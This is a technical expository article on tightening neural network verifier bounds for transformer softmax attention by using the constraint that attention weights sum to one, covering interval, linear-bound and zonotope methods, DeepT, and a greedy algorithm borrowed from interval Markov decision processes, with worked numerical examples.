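# Using the sum-to-one property of softmax to tighten bounds on attention weights

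## What must a verifier know about softmax attention?

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to exactly one. Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models and many image classifiers, use softmax in attention, the operation that mixes information between tokens (words, pieces of words or patches of an image). The softmax outputs, called attention weights, determine how much each token contributes to the mix. A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about a network for every input in some region at once, by replacing the network's true behaviour with bounds that are easier to compute. Many verifiers bound each attention weight separately and ignore that the weights add up to one, so their bounds allow combinations of weights that no input can produce. Verifiers can take the sum into account in several ways, which differ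 in how much computation they need and how much they tighten the bounds.

### The robustness question

Suppose a classifier correctly labels an input x_0, such as an image of a handwritten seven or a favourable film review. The robustness question is whether any input within a small distance ε of x_0 gets a different label. For images, the distance is usually the largest change to any one pixel. For text, verifiers move the vectors that represent the words, in the hope of covering attacks that swap a word for a synonym. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the first verifier for transformers, poses the question as minimising the margin m(x), the network's score for the correct class minus its score for some other class, over all inputs within ε of x_0. If the minimum is positive for every other class, no input in that region gets a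 different label.

Testing cannot settle this because there are too many possible inputs. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* that an image from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits has 784 pixels, so even two values per pixel give 2^784 images. Exact minimisation is NP-hard even for simple networks, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. Most verifiers therefore compute a lower bound on the smallest margin. They do this by looking for the worst case in a relaxation, a larger and simpler set that contains every value the network can produce.

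A bound is sound if no input in the region can violate it. Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) expresses this as a requirement that the set the verifier computes include every output the network gives on the region. A sound lower bound is a proof if it is positive, but it may be far from the true value. If the smallest margin is really 0.4, a verifier that returns 0.1 has certified the input, while one that returns −0.3 has proved nothing, though its bound is also sound. A bound of −0.3 is compatible with both a safe input and one that an attacker can break. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, call this outcome a false alarm, in which the relaxed outputs violate the property but the real ones do not. As a result, Ataei (2026) notes in *Conic Certification of Transformer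 Attention*, nobody can tell a weak certificate from a fragile model. False alarms also lower a verifier's certification rate, the share of test inputs for which it proves that the prediction cannot change.

These definitions assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that the guarantees of the kinds of verifiers described below can fail when the network runs on actual hardware.

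### One row of attention

An attention head multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to produce three new vectors, a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the head compares that token's query q with the key k_j of every token j that it may attend to, usually including itself:

s_j = q·k_j / √d

where d is the length of the key vectors. The numbers s_j are the attention scores. Softmax turns them into attention weights, and the output y is the sum of the value vectors v_j in those proportions:

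a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

y = Σ_j a_j v_j

One query with its scores and weights makes up one row. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the first score rises to 3, the weights become 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The second and third weights roughly halve even though their scores are unchanged, because all three weights share a denominator.

Dividing top and bottom by exp(s_j) gives a second form, which Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, prefer for its numerical stability:

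a_j = 1 / (1 + Σ_{k≠j} exp(s_k − s_j))

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged. With two tokens, the first weight is the logistic sigmoid a_1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = s_1 − s_2, and the second is a_2 = 1 − a_1.

The weights themselves go no further than this row. What reaches the layers above is y, and along any fixed direction g the output measures

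g·y = Σ_j a_j (g·v_j) = c·a, with c_j = g·v_j.

The row therefore matters only through weighted sums of this kind. Ataei gives an example for language models in which g is the difference between the output vectors of two candidate words. In that case, c·a is the head's direct contribution to the margin between those words, provided the scale of the final normalisation stays fixed.

There are two complications, since the layers above are not linear and the value vectors move with the input as well. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, deal with both by working backwards from the margin. A linear lower bound on the layers above gives an inequality of the form

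m(x) ≥ b + Σ_rows Σ_j a_j z_j

in which b is a constant and z_j is what token j's value vector contributes to the margin. The verifier then replaces each z_j with a number c_j that z_j never goes below in the region. This step is sound because a_j is never negative, so a smaller coefficient can only lower the sum. For each row there remains one problem, to find how small c·a can get with c fixed. With c = (3, 1, −2), the two sets of weights computed above give 2.06 and 2.56. A verifier does not need tight bounds on the individual weights for their own sake. It needs a tight bound on this sum.

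### Three ways to describe a set of values

A verifier must pass a description of all possible values from layer to layer, and the form of that description determines which relations between neurons are preserved. A row with two tokens, whose score difference d ranges from −1 to 1, is enough to compare the usual forms. Each attention weight then ranges from 0.269 to 0.731, and the two weights always sum to one.

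Intervals require the least computation. The verifier stores only a lower and an upper bound for each variable, so the possible pairs (a_1, a_2) fill a square. The square contains (0.731, 0.731), where both tokens get most of the attention. The intervals alone allow the weights to sum to anything from 0.54 to 1.46. Albarghouthi calls intervals non-relational and gives a simpler example, a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always zero, but for x between 0 and 1 interval arithmetic returns the range from −1 to 1. The score box, the set of all score vectors in which each score lies in its own interval, describes the scores before softmax in the same non-relational way.

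Linear bound propagation bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions of earlier neurons. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced one such method, CROWN, which encloses each activation function between two straight lines over the range of its input. To bound an output from above, CROWN works back through the layers, substituting the upper line wherever a neuron's coefficient is positive and the lower line wherever it is negative. The result is a linear function of the network's inputs, and its maximum over a small ball has a closed-form expression.

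DeepPoly, the system of Singh and colleagues, follows the same principle, and a piece of their worked example shows the gain. Two inputs x_1 and x_2 range from −1 to 1, and two neurons compute

x_5 = max(0, x_1 + x_2)

x_6 = max(0, x_1 − x_2)

Both neurons lie between 0 and 2, so interval bounds limit their sum to 4. DeepPoly's upper lines are x_5 ≤ 0.5(x_1 + x_2) + 1 and x_6 ≤ 0.5(x_1 − x_2) + 1. When the verifier adds them, x_2 cancels and the bound becomes x_1 + 2, which is at most 3. Checking the four corners of the input square confirms that the true maximum is 2. The linear bounds therefore remove half of the interval bound's excess.

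The same cancellation works on attention weights. In the two-token row, a valid pair of lines for the first weight is

0.466 + 0.197d ≤ a_1 ≤ 0.534 + 0.197d

and the second weight obeys the same inequalities with −0.197d in place of 0.197d. Adding the two pairs removes d and confines the sum to between 0.93 and 1.07. That is far better than the intervals, though still not exactly one. It also depends on the choice of lines, because with unequal slopes part of d would stay in the sum.

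A zonotope is a set built from a centre plus multiples of shared noise symbols, which are variables that each range over an interval, usually from −1 to 1. Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, use zonotopes in their verifier DeepZ and write every variable as

x = α_0 + α_1 ε_1 + … + α_p ε_p

where α_0 is the centre and the ε_i are the noise symbols. The range of x is the centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of the other coefficients. The useful part is that two variables can contain the same symbol. The pair (0.5 + 0.2ε_1, 0.5 + 0.2ε_2), with a different symbol in each coordinate, is a square, no better than intervals. The pair (0.5 + 0.2ε_1, 0.5 − 0.2ε_1) is a line segment on which one coordinate falls by exactly as much as the other rises, and every point of it adds up to one.

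Zonotopes pass through affine maps (multiplication by fixed matrices and addition of constants) without any loss, a standard result that *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) restates. Nonlinear functions are another matter. For each of these DeepZ adds a fresh noise symbol to cover the approximation error. Writing the score difference as d = ε_1 and applying DeepZ's rule for the sigmoid to each weight separately gives, after rounding:

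a_1 = 0.5 + 0.197ε_1 + 0.034ε_2

a_2 = 0.5 − 0.197ε_1 + 0.034ε_3

The opposite signs on ε_1 mean that one weight falls when the other rises. The weights sum to 1 + 0.034(ε_2 + ε_3), which again ranges from 0.93 to 1.07. The sum can still differ from 1 because the zonotope lets ε_2 and ε_3 vary independently. In the real network, the error in a_2 is exactly the negative of the error in a_1, so ε_3 should equal −ε_2.

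Unlike intervals, linear bounds and zonotopes can express that one token's attention weight rises as another's falls, but neither guarantees by itself that the total gained equals the total lost.

### The sum-to-one condition as a triangle

The missing guarantee is the sum-to-one condition, under which the attention weights in a row are nonnegative and add up to exactly one. The vectors that satisfy it form the simplex. For two tokens, the simplex is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a diagonal of the unit square. For three tokens, it is a triangle inside the unit cube with corners at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each corner represents attention placed entirely on one token, and the centre represents an even split among the three. Softmax outputs are strictly positive, so they can get arbitrarily close to the triangle's edges but never reach them. For n tokens, the simplex has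 n − 1 dimensions, so it has zero volume within the n-dimensional unit cube.

On the triangle, c·a is a weighted average of the coefficients, so it always lies between the smallest and the largest of them. For c = (3, 1, −2), that range is −2 to 3, while over the whole cube it is −2 to 4. The difference grows when the coefficients share a large common offset. Adding 10 to each coefficient shifts c·a by exactly 10 on the triangle, so it lies between 8 and 13, but the range over the cube becomes 0 to 32.

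In practice, interval bounds on the three weights give the verifier a box smaller than the cube. The sum-to-one condition then leaves only the part of the triangle inside that box, a polygon with at most six sides. Unless the weights are fixed, their upper bounds sum to more than one and their lower bounds sum to less than one, so no input can put all three weights at their upper bounds or all three at their lower bounds.

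How a verifier can use the sum-to-one condition depends on how it represents sets. Wei and colleagues observe that the condition is linear in the weights, so a method that passes its constraints to a convex optimiser can include it directly. They also note that Shi and colleagues did not use it in their linear bounds, whereas Bonaert and colleagues did in DeepT, a verifier that works with zonotopes. Linear bound propagation has no obvious way to include the condition. It bounds each neuron in terms of earlier neurons, and *STR-Cert* (2024), a work on certifying text-recognition models, points out that no linear combination of earlier neurons expresses the condition.

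## How much precision is lost when each attention weight is bounded separately?

Shi and colleagues' verifier bounds attention weights without using the sum-to-one condition. It breaks softmax into four steps: take the exponential of each score, add the exponentials, take the reciprocal of the sum, and multiply each exponential by that reciprocal. It then propagates linear bounds through each step in turn, until every attention weight is bounded between two linear functions of the perturbed word vectors.

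The exponential and the reciprocal of a positive number both curve upwards. A straight line through the two endpoints of an interval therefore lies above the curve, and any tangent lies below it. Shi and colleagues normally take the tangent at the midpoint. For the exponential they move it to the left when the interval is wide, because the tangent would otherwise fall below zero and the reciprocal of the sum would have no finite bound. For a product xy, with x between l_x and u_x and y between l_y and u_y, they use

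l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y ≤ xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y

and prove that no other linear bounds leave a smaller average gap over that rectangle.

Every step is sound, and the product rule is optimal by that measure, but chaining the steps loses precision. The numerator of a_j, exp(s_j), is also a term in the sum in the denominator. The product rule must still hold for every combination of the numerator and the reciprocal of the denominator in the rectangle, including the impossible case in which exp(s_j) is at its largest while the sum that contains it is at its smallest.

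Take three tokens whose scores each lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and treat the scores as the inputs. The rules for the exponential give

1 + s_j ≤ exp(s_j) ≤ 1.128 + 1.042 s_j

so the sum lies between 1.5 and 4.946, and the linear bounds on its reciprocal range from 0.144 to 0.667. The product rule then yields

0.220 + 0.094 s_j − 0.050 r_j ≤ a_j ≤ 0.651 + 0.627 s_j − 0.067 r_j

where r_j is the sum of the other two scores. Over the whole box these lines confine each weight to between 0.122 and 1.032, so the upper bound is larger than any share of attention can be. At the centre of the box, where all three scores are zero and each weight is exactly one third, the lines still allow the weights to total anything from 0.66 to 1.95. For the weighted sum with c = (0, 1, 2), they give a range of 0.511 to 2.893, although no weighted average of 0, 1 and 2 can exceed 2.

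Wider intervals lose much more precision. If the scores range from −1.5 to 1.5, the tangent has to move left. With the safety margin of 0.01 that Shi and colleagues suggest, the lower bound on each exponential drops to 0.006 and the lower bound on the sum to 0.018. The reciprocal can then reach 55.5, and the upper bound on a single attention weight is about 249, while the real maximum is 0.91. A verifier could cap each bound at one, but this would not force the weights to sum to one.

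Wei and colleagues found similar behaviour in a test on randomly generated scores. They compared a linear upper bound, which combines the better parts of Shi and colleagues' formulas and DeepT's, with a constant bound, which is the same wherever the scores lie in the box. When the attention weight tended to be small, the average gap between the bound and the true weight was at least ten times larger for the linear bound than for the constant one.

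Shi and colleagues tested whole networks by measuring the certified distance, which is the farthest one word's vector can move before the proof fails. They used small sentiment classifiers with up to three layers and averaged over ten correctly classified sentences. For comparison, they searched the vocabulary for the nearest replacement word that changes the label. On Yelp reviews, with Euclidean distance and the most sensitive word position, the one-layer model's certified distance was 0.384, or 55% of the 0.695 distance to the nearest such word. With three layers it was 0.042, or 5% of 0.826. On film reviews, the percentage fell from 75% with one layer to 34% with three. Plain interval bounds certified a distance of only 0.00014 for the one-layer Yelp model.

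These gaps combine the effect of the missing sum-to-one condition with looseness from the dot products that produce the scores, the multiplication by value vectors, and the layers outside attention. The nearest harmful word may also be further away than the nearest harmful vector, in which case part of the gap is not looseness. A single row with fixed coefficients isolates the condition's effect.

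### The exact range of one weight

A verifier does not need a chain of relaxations to bound one attention weight, because the weight rises with its own score and falls with every other score. Over a score box in which each s_k lies between l_k and u_k, a_j is therefore highest when its own score is at the top of its interval and all the others are at the bottom. It is lowest in the reverse case:

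U_j = exp(u_j) / (exp(u_j) + Σ_{k≠j} exp(l_k))

L_j = exp(l_j) / (exp(l_j) + Σ_{k≠j} exp(u_k))

Both corners belong to the score box, so no sound method that uses only the box can improve on L_j or U_j. Wei and colleagues use L_j and U_j as the constant bounds in their comparison. They write both in terms of the differences s_k − s_j, which lets a verifier substitute tighter bounds on the differences if it has them. Such bounds often exist, because a change to the input may raise two scores together and leave their difference almost unchanged.

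In the three-token example, exp(0.5) is 1.649 and exp(−0.5) is 0.607. Each weight therefore lies between

0.607 / (0.607 + 2 × 1.649) = 0.155

and

1.649 / (1.649 + 2 × 0.607) = 0.576.

That is less than half the width of the range that the chained relaxation gives, from a simpler calculation.

### From single weights to a weighted sum

Suppose the layers above the row measure c·a with c = (0, 1, 2). If the verifier knows only the three separate ranges, it gets the lower bound by setting every weight to 0.155 and the upper bound by setting every weight to 0.576:

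0.466 ≤ c·a ≤ 1.728

At the lower end, the weights account for less than half of the attention, and at the upper end for 173% of it. Adding the sum-to-one condition narrows the range to

0.579 ≤ c·a ≤ 1.421

while the true range over the score box, which the exact method of Rezazadeh and Davoodi yields, is 0.636 to 1.364. The widths are 1.262, 0.842 and 0.728. Separate bounds thus exceed the true width by 0.534, and the condition cuts this excess to 0.113, removing about 79% of it.

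The middle answer is the solution of a small linear program that minimises c·a over all weights that lie in their ranges and sum to one. A greedy algorithm solves it without a general-purpose solver. It starts every weight at its lower bound L_j, which leaves 1 − Σ L_j of attention to assign. It then goes through the tokens from the smallest coefficient to the largest, raising each weight to its upper bound U_j while enough attention remains. The first weight that cannot reach its upper bound is raised by whatever is left, and all later weights stay at their lower bounds. For the maximum, the algorithm goes through the tokens in the opposite order.

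In the example, the lower bounds use up 0.466 and leave 0.534. The first token has coefficient 0 and can take 0.421 before it reaches 0.576. The remaining 0.113 goes to the second token, which ends at 0.269, and the third stays at 0.155. The weighted sum is

0 × 0.576 + 1 × 0.269 + 2 × 0.155 = 0.579.

To see why no other choice does better, let a* be the greedy solution and t the coefficient of the token at which the attention ran out. Take any other vector a that satisfies the same constraints. Both vectors sum to one, so subtracting t from every coefficient does not change the difference between their weighted sums:

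c·a − c·a* = Σ_j (c_j − t)(a_j − a*_j)

Tokens with c_j below t have their largest possible weight in a*, so both factors are negative or zero. Tokens with c_j above t have their smallest possible weight, so both factors are positive or zero. No term is negative, so c·a is at least c·a*.

The minimising weights depend on the coefficients only through their order, so changing c from (0, 1, 2) to (0, 1, 200) changes the minimum but not the weights. Sorting is the only step that takes more than one pass over the row, so the running time for n tokens grows as n log n.

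### Where the greedy algorithm comes from

People who study decisions under uncertainty have long used this algorithm. In a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions, each action leads to one of several next states with known probabilities. In an interval Markov decision process, each probability may lie anywhere in a given interval. The worst case for an action is the choice of probabilities that minimizes the expected value of the next state while staying within the intervals and summing to one. This is the same linear program, with the values of the next states as coefficients and the probabilities as weights.

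In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) give the greedy algorithm in full and call the unassigned probability the budget. They credit the efficient solution to Nilim and El Ghaoui, who presented it as a bisection method in 2005, and the more explicit form to 2012 work by Katoen and colleagues on interval Markov chains, which date back to 1991. Givan, Leach and Dean (1997) introduced interval probabilities to decision processes in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*. They used the intervals, among other things, to merge many similar states into one and record how much the transition probabilities vary within the group. A neural network verifier does much the same when it covers a whole region of inputs with one interval per weight.

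The problem has a solution only if the lower bounds sum to at most one and the upper bounds to at least one. Sound bounds on attention weights always meet this condition. Wu and Koutsoukos (2008), in *Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, include the condition in the definition of their model, which they use to bound the probability that a system reaches a desired set of states. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) solves a minimisation of this kind for each state and action in every round of its algorithm.

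A second line of work studied the set of solutions itself. De Campos, Huete and Moral analysed probability intervals in 1994, and *Upper Entropy for 2-Monotone Lower Probabilities* (2026) defines the set they induce as the part of the simplex in which each probability lies in its interval. For attention this is the polygon left when the ranges of the weights cut the triangle. For any group of tokens A, let μ(A) be the smallest total weight that the group can have. When the single-weight ranges are exact, it is

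μ(A) = max(Σ_{j in A} L_j, 1 − Σ_{j not in A} U_j)

because the group can shrink no further than its own lower bounds, and no further than the point where all other tokens are at their upper bounds. De Campos and colleagues proved that μ is 2-monotone, which means that μ(A ∪ B) + μ(A ∩ B) is never smaller than μ(A) + μ(B).

This property explains why sorting is enough. For 2-monotone functions, a lemma in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) equates the smallest possible expectation with a quantity called the Choquet integral. With the coefficients in increasing order, the integral is

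c_1 + (c_2 − c_1) μ({2, …, n}) + (c_3 − c_2) μ({3, …, n}) + … + (c_n − c_{n−1}) μ({n})

In the example, tokens 2 and 3 together must have at least 1 − 0.576 = 0.424 of the attention, and token 3 alone at least 0.155. The integral is 0 + 0.424 + 0.155 = 0.579, as before. In general, the smallest total weight of the k tokens with the largest coefficients could occur at a different point of the polygon for each k. 2-monotonicity guarantees that a single point achieves all these minima, and the greedy algorithm finds it.

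In an interval Markov decision process, every probability vector in the polygon is possible, so the greedy answer is exact, but for softmax the polygon is a relaxation that also contains weight vectors no scores in the box can produce. The greedy solution (0.576, 0.269, 0.155) is one of these. It gives the first token 3.7 times as much attention as the third, but the ratio of those two weights is exp(s_1 − s_3), which cannot exceed exp(1) = 2.72 when the scores differ by at most one. A first weight of 0.576 requires both other scores to be −0.5, which gives the other two tokens 0.212 each and a weighted sum of 0.636. The bound of 0.579 is sound, but no scores in the box reach it.

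### The effect of a constant offset

The 79% in the example depends heavily on the choice of coefficients. Adding an offset t to every coefficient shifts the true weighted sum by exactly t, but shifts the separate bounds by different amounts. If all the coefficients are nonnegative and t is positive, the lower bound in the three-token example rises by only 0.466t and the upper bound by 1.728t. Each unit of offset therefore widens the range by 1.262, although the offset adds no uncertainty. With c = (100, 101, 102), separate bounds give a range of about 47.1 to 174.6, while the sum-to-one condition gives 100.579 to 101.421, the same width as without the offset.

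The same score box produces the following ranges for several choices of c.

| Coefficients | Separate ranges | With the sum-to-one condition | True range | Excess width removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.155 to 0.576 | 0.155 to 0.576 | 0.155 to 0.576 | no excess |
| (0, 1, 1) | 0.311 to 1.152 | 0.424 to 0.845 | 0.424 to 0.845 | 100% |
| (−1, 0, 1) | −0.421 to 0.421 | −0.421 to 0.421 | −0.364 to 0.364 | 0% |
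| (0, 1, 2) | 0.466 to 1.728 | 0.579 to 1.421 | 0.636 to 1.364 | 79% |
| (100, 101, 102) | 47.1 to 174.6 | 100.579 to 101.421 | 100.636 to 101.364 | 99.9% |

The last three rows describe the same problem up to an offset, yet the share of the excess width that the sum-to-one condition removes ranges from none to nearly all. This percentage therefore depends as much on where the coefficients are centred as on softmax. The width left after applying the condition is 0.842 in all three rows, against a true width of 0.728.

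A verifier can also compute the greedy bound by subtracting a number t from every coefficient, bounding the weights separately, and adding t back. Every choice of t gives a sound lower bound, and the best choice is the t from the proof above, which is the coefficient of the token at which the attention ran out. For the row (−1, 0, 1), t is 1. The separate lower bound after the subtraction is −0.421, and adding 1 back gives 0.579. Verifiers that work with linear bounds can instead replace one weight with one minus the others, which is equivalent to choosing that token's coefficient as t.

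Offsets arise naturally in transformers. In the models that Rezazadeh and Davoodi verify, the value vector of token j is a matrix times the token's vector, plus a fixed bias vector b_V shared by all tokens. Along a direction g, the bias adds g·b_V to every coefficient. In the real network, this offset passes through attention unchanged because the weights sum to one. A verifier with separate bounds multiplies it by an uncertain total weight, so the contribution of a known constant becomes uncertain. Any component that all the token vectors share has the same effect.

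The uncertain total also gets wider as rows get longer. If each of n scores lies in the same interval of width w, the separate ranges allow the weights to sum to anything between

n / (1 + (n − 1) exp(w)) and n exp(w) / (exp(w) + n − 1).

If every score lies in the same interval of width w = 1, the separate bounds allow the attention weights to sum to anything from 0.466 to 1.728 with three tokens, and from 0.370 to 2.672 with a hundred. As n grows, these limits approach exp(−w) and exp(w). For w = 3 they approach about 0.05 and 20, so a shared offset of 1 in the coefficients would add an uncertainty of about 20 to the weighted sum, even though its true contribution is always 1.

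### Why exact single-weight ranges do not get tighter

It might seem that a verifier could use the condition to improve the range of each weight first and then carry on with separate ranges. If the other weights must take up at least Σ_{k≠j} L_k of the attention, token j can have at most what is left, and a similar argument applies to its lower bound:

a_j ≤ 1 − Σ_{k≠j} L_k

a_j ≥ 1 − Σ_{k≠j} U_k

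In the three-token example, these inequalities give an upper bound of 0.689 and a lower bound of −0.152, both weaker than the verifier's existing bounds of 0.576 and 0.155.

In every score box, the sum-to-one condition cannot tighten the exact range [L_j, U_j] of a single weight a_j. At the corner of the box where a_j equals U_j, the weights are a softmax output, so they are nonnegative and sum to one. Each of them also lies within its own exact range, because the corner belongs to the box. Any upper bound on a_j below U_j would therefore exclude weights that satisfy all the constraints. The corner where a_j equals L_j rules out a higher lower bound in the same way.

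*Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations* (2008) calls a set of probability intervals with this property reachable, meaning that for each bound, some probability distribution within the intervals attains it. *Credal Valuation Networks for Machine Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2022) derives the corresponding inequality, U_j + Σ_{k≠j} L_k ≤ 1. It holds because a distribution that attains U_j must sum to one, and its other entries are at least their lower bounds. In the example, the left side is 0.887.

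If the single-weight bounds are loose, the sum-to-one condition can tighten them. The chained relaxation put each weight between 0.122 and 1.032. Since the other two weights sum to at least 0.245, the condition lowers the upper bound to 0.755, still well above the exact bound of 0.576. Applying the greedy algorithm to these looser ranges with c = (0, 1, 2) gives 0.367 to 1.633, a width of 1.266. Exact ranges without the condition give almost the same width, 1.262. In this example, a verifier needs both exact ranges and the condition to reduce the width to 0.842.

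For a verifier that already computes the exact range of each attention weight, the sum-to-one condition is therefore useful only if the verifier keeps it until it forms the weighted sum. Checking the condition inside the softmax layer and then passing on one interval per weight does not tighten the bounds.

### Two tokens

With two tokens, the condition removes all of the excess. The second weight is 1 − a_1, so the weighted sum depends on the first weight alone:

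c·a = c_2 + (c_1 − c_2) a_1

As the scores vary continuously over the box, a_1 takes exactly the values from L_1 to U_1. The weighted sum therefore takes exactly the values between c_2 + (c_1 − c_2) L_1 and c_2 + (c_1 − c_2) U_1. If both scores lie between −0.5 and 0.5, each weight again lies between 0.269 and 0.731. For c = (1, 2), separate bounds give 0.807 to 2.193, while adding the sum-to-one condition gives the true range, 1.269 to 1.731.

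## How does DeepT build the condition into a zonotope?

A zonotope satisfies the sum-to-one equality if the centres of the weights in a row add up to one and the coefficients of each noise symbol add up to zero across the row. The usual softmax approximations do not produce such coefficients, so a verifier has to adjust them afterwards.

DeepT makes this kind of adjustment. Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues designed DeepT to pass zonotopes through a whole transformer, including the softmax and the dot products in attention (*Fast and precise certification of transformers*, 2021).

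### A zonotope for perturbed word vectors

The *DeepT* code documentation lists two kinds of attack that the verifier covers. An attacker can replace words with synonyms, or move word vectors anywhere within a ball of a given radius. The ball's shape depends on how distance is measured.

An ordinary zonotope suits a ball shaped like a box, where each coordinate moves independently, but it fits a Euclidean ball badly. Suppose a word vector has 100 coordinates, can move by a Euclidean distance of at most r, and feeds into a neuron that adds up all its coordinates. The neuron's value can change by at most 10r, but over the smallest box that contains the ball, it can change by 100r.

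Bonaert and colleagues therefore extended the zonotope to what they call a multi-norm zonotope. It has a second group of noise symbols φ_i, which share a single limit on their joint size:

x = α_0 + Σ_i α_i φ_i + Σ_i β_i ε_i, with ‖φ‖_p ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ ε_i ≤ 1

For Euclidean distance, p is 2 and the range of x is α_0 plus or minus

√(Σ_i α_i²) + Σ_i |β_i|.

If distance is the sum of the changes to all coordinates, p is 1 and the largest |α_i| replaces the square root. In the example with 100 coordinates, the formula for p = 2 gives exactly 10r.

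The φ_i describe the input. Each approximation error inside the network lies in its own interval, so it gets an ordinary noise symbol. The sum-to-one condition concerns these errors, and examples with ordinary symbols are enough to show how it works.

### Subtracting the scores first

DeepT avoids the product step in Shi and colleagues' chain of relaxations by using the second form of softmax, a_i = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(s_j − s_i)).

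This method requires only subtraction, exponential, sum and reciprocal, according to the documentation of boundlab, a separate software library that implements the method and credits it to DeepT. However, it uses more exponentials than the first form. A row with n tokens has n(n − 1) differences, so a row of 100 tokens needs 9,900 exponentials, compared with 100 in the first form.

Subtraction is exact in a zonotope, as Bonaert and colleagues note for affine operations in general, and any noise that two scores share cancels. Take three scores that mostly move together:

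s_j = 0.45ε_0 + 0.05ε_j, for j = 1, 2, 3

Each score ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, as in the three-token example above. With intervals alone, the difference between two scores could range from −1 to 1. In the zonotope, the difference is 0.05ε_2 − 0.05ε_1, which stays between −0.1 and 0.1. With these limits, the formula above bounds each weight between 0.311 and 0.356, whereas the score box allows 0.155 to 0.576.

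The common part 0.45ε_0 has no real effect on the weights, and the subtraction keeps it out of their zonotope. Polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products of noise symbols, benefit from the same subtraction in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026).

### How approximation errors break the sum

The standard rule for approximating the exponential and the reciprocal encloses each curve between two parallel lines. The line halfway between them becomes the new affine expression, and a new noise symbol covers the distance to either line. The lower line is a tangent to the curve, and the area between the lines is smallest when they have the same slope as the straight line through the curve's endpoints.

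For softmax, the smallest area is not always the best choice. Between −1 and 1, the tangent that gives the smallest area falls to −0.19 at the left end, although an exponential is never negative. With three tokens, the denominator could then drop to 0.62 and its reciprocal could reach 1.61. *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* (Winninger, Urban and Wei, 2025) derives where the tangent must touch the curve to prevent this. Over an interval from l to u, the point of contact must be at or below l + 1 for an exponential, and at or above u/2 for a reciprocal.

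These two rules keep every attention weight between 0 and 1, however wide the scores' intervals are. The exponentials are never negative, so the denominator is at least 1. The upper line for the reciprocal starts at the curve's left endpoint, which is at most 1, and slopes downwards. The lower line never goes below 0.

Now let the three scores vary independently, s_j = 0.5ε_j. Each difference d between two scores ranges from −1 to 1, and the rule for the exponential gives

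exp(d) = 1.359 + d + 0.359η

where η is a fresh symbol. The denominator of a_1 contains two such exponentials and ranges from 1 to 6.437. After the rule for the reciprocal, the first weight is

a_1 = 0.5 + 0.0483(2ε_1 − ε_2 − ε_3) + 0.307η_1

The single symbol η_1 stands for three errors, two from the exponentials and one from the reciprocal. Merging them loses nothing because none of them appears anywhere else. The other two weights have the same form:

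a_2 = 0.5 + 0.0483(2ε_2 − ε_1 − ε_3) + 0.307η_2

a_3 = 0.5 + 0.0483(2ε_3 − ε_1 − ε_2) + 0.307η_3

When the verifier adds the three weights, ε_1, ε_2 and ε_3 cancel completely:

a_1 + a_2 + a_3 = 1.5 + 0.307(η_1 + η_2 + η_3)

The sum can be anything from 0.579 to 2.421, entirely because of the approximation errors. Its centre is 1.5 because the middle lines lie above the curves for most of the interval. When all three scores are zero, each real weight is one third, but the expression for it is centred on one half.

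As in the two-token row, the zonotope has no record that the real errors depend on one another.

### Rewriting the weights so that they sum to one

The equality a_1 + … + a_n = 1 supplies the missing relation. Two tokens are enough to see how. Suppose that softmax has produced

a_1 = 0.55 + 0.2ε_1 + 0.1ε_2

a_2 = 0.5 − 0.2ε_1 + 0.05ε_3

where ε_1 comes from an earlier layer and ε_2 and ε_3 are approximation errors. The first weight lies between 0.25 and 0.85, the second between 0.25 and 0.75. Their sum is 1.05 + 0.1ε_2 + 0.05ε_3. Setting it to one gives

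ε_2 = −0.5 − 0.5ε_3

so ε_2 lies between −1 and 0, and the largest possible value of a_1 falls from 0.85 to 0.75.

A general refinement has to rewrite one weight so that its coefficients are as small as possible, carry the change over to the other weights, and narrow the ranges of the noise symbols. These steps follow from the algebra of zonotopes, but DeepT's implementation may differ in detail.

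**Rewriting one weight.** Write each weight as a_j = h_j + Σ_i b_ji ε_i, and let r be the amount by which the weights exceed one:

r = Σ_j a_j − 1 = R_0 + Σ_i R_i ε_i

Here R_0 is the sum of the centres minus one, and R_i is the sum of the coefficients of ε_i over all the weights. For every real input, r is zero. The verifier may therefore subtract any multiple v of r from a weight without excluding a value that the network can produce. The first weight becomes a_1 − v r, and its coefficients have the total size

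T(v) = Σ_i |b_1i − v R_i|.

This is half the width of the weight's range. In the example, T(v) = 0.2 + 0.1|1 − v| + 0.05|v|, which is smallest at v = 1. The rewritten weight is

a_1 = 0.5 + 0.2ε_1 − 0.05ε_3

with a range of 0.25 to 0.75.

The minimisation is easy because T is convex and piecewise linear. Its slope changes only at the ratios b_1i / R_i, so T always has a minimum at one of them. Sorting the E ratios takes O(E log E) time, and a single pass then finds the ratio where the slope changes sign. Setting v to that ratio makes the corresponding symbol's coefficient zero, which removes the symbol from the weight. In the example, this happens to ε_2. For a multi-norm zonotope, the φ_i contribute a norm instead of a sum of absolute values. The function is still convex, but its minimum may lie between two ratios.

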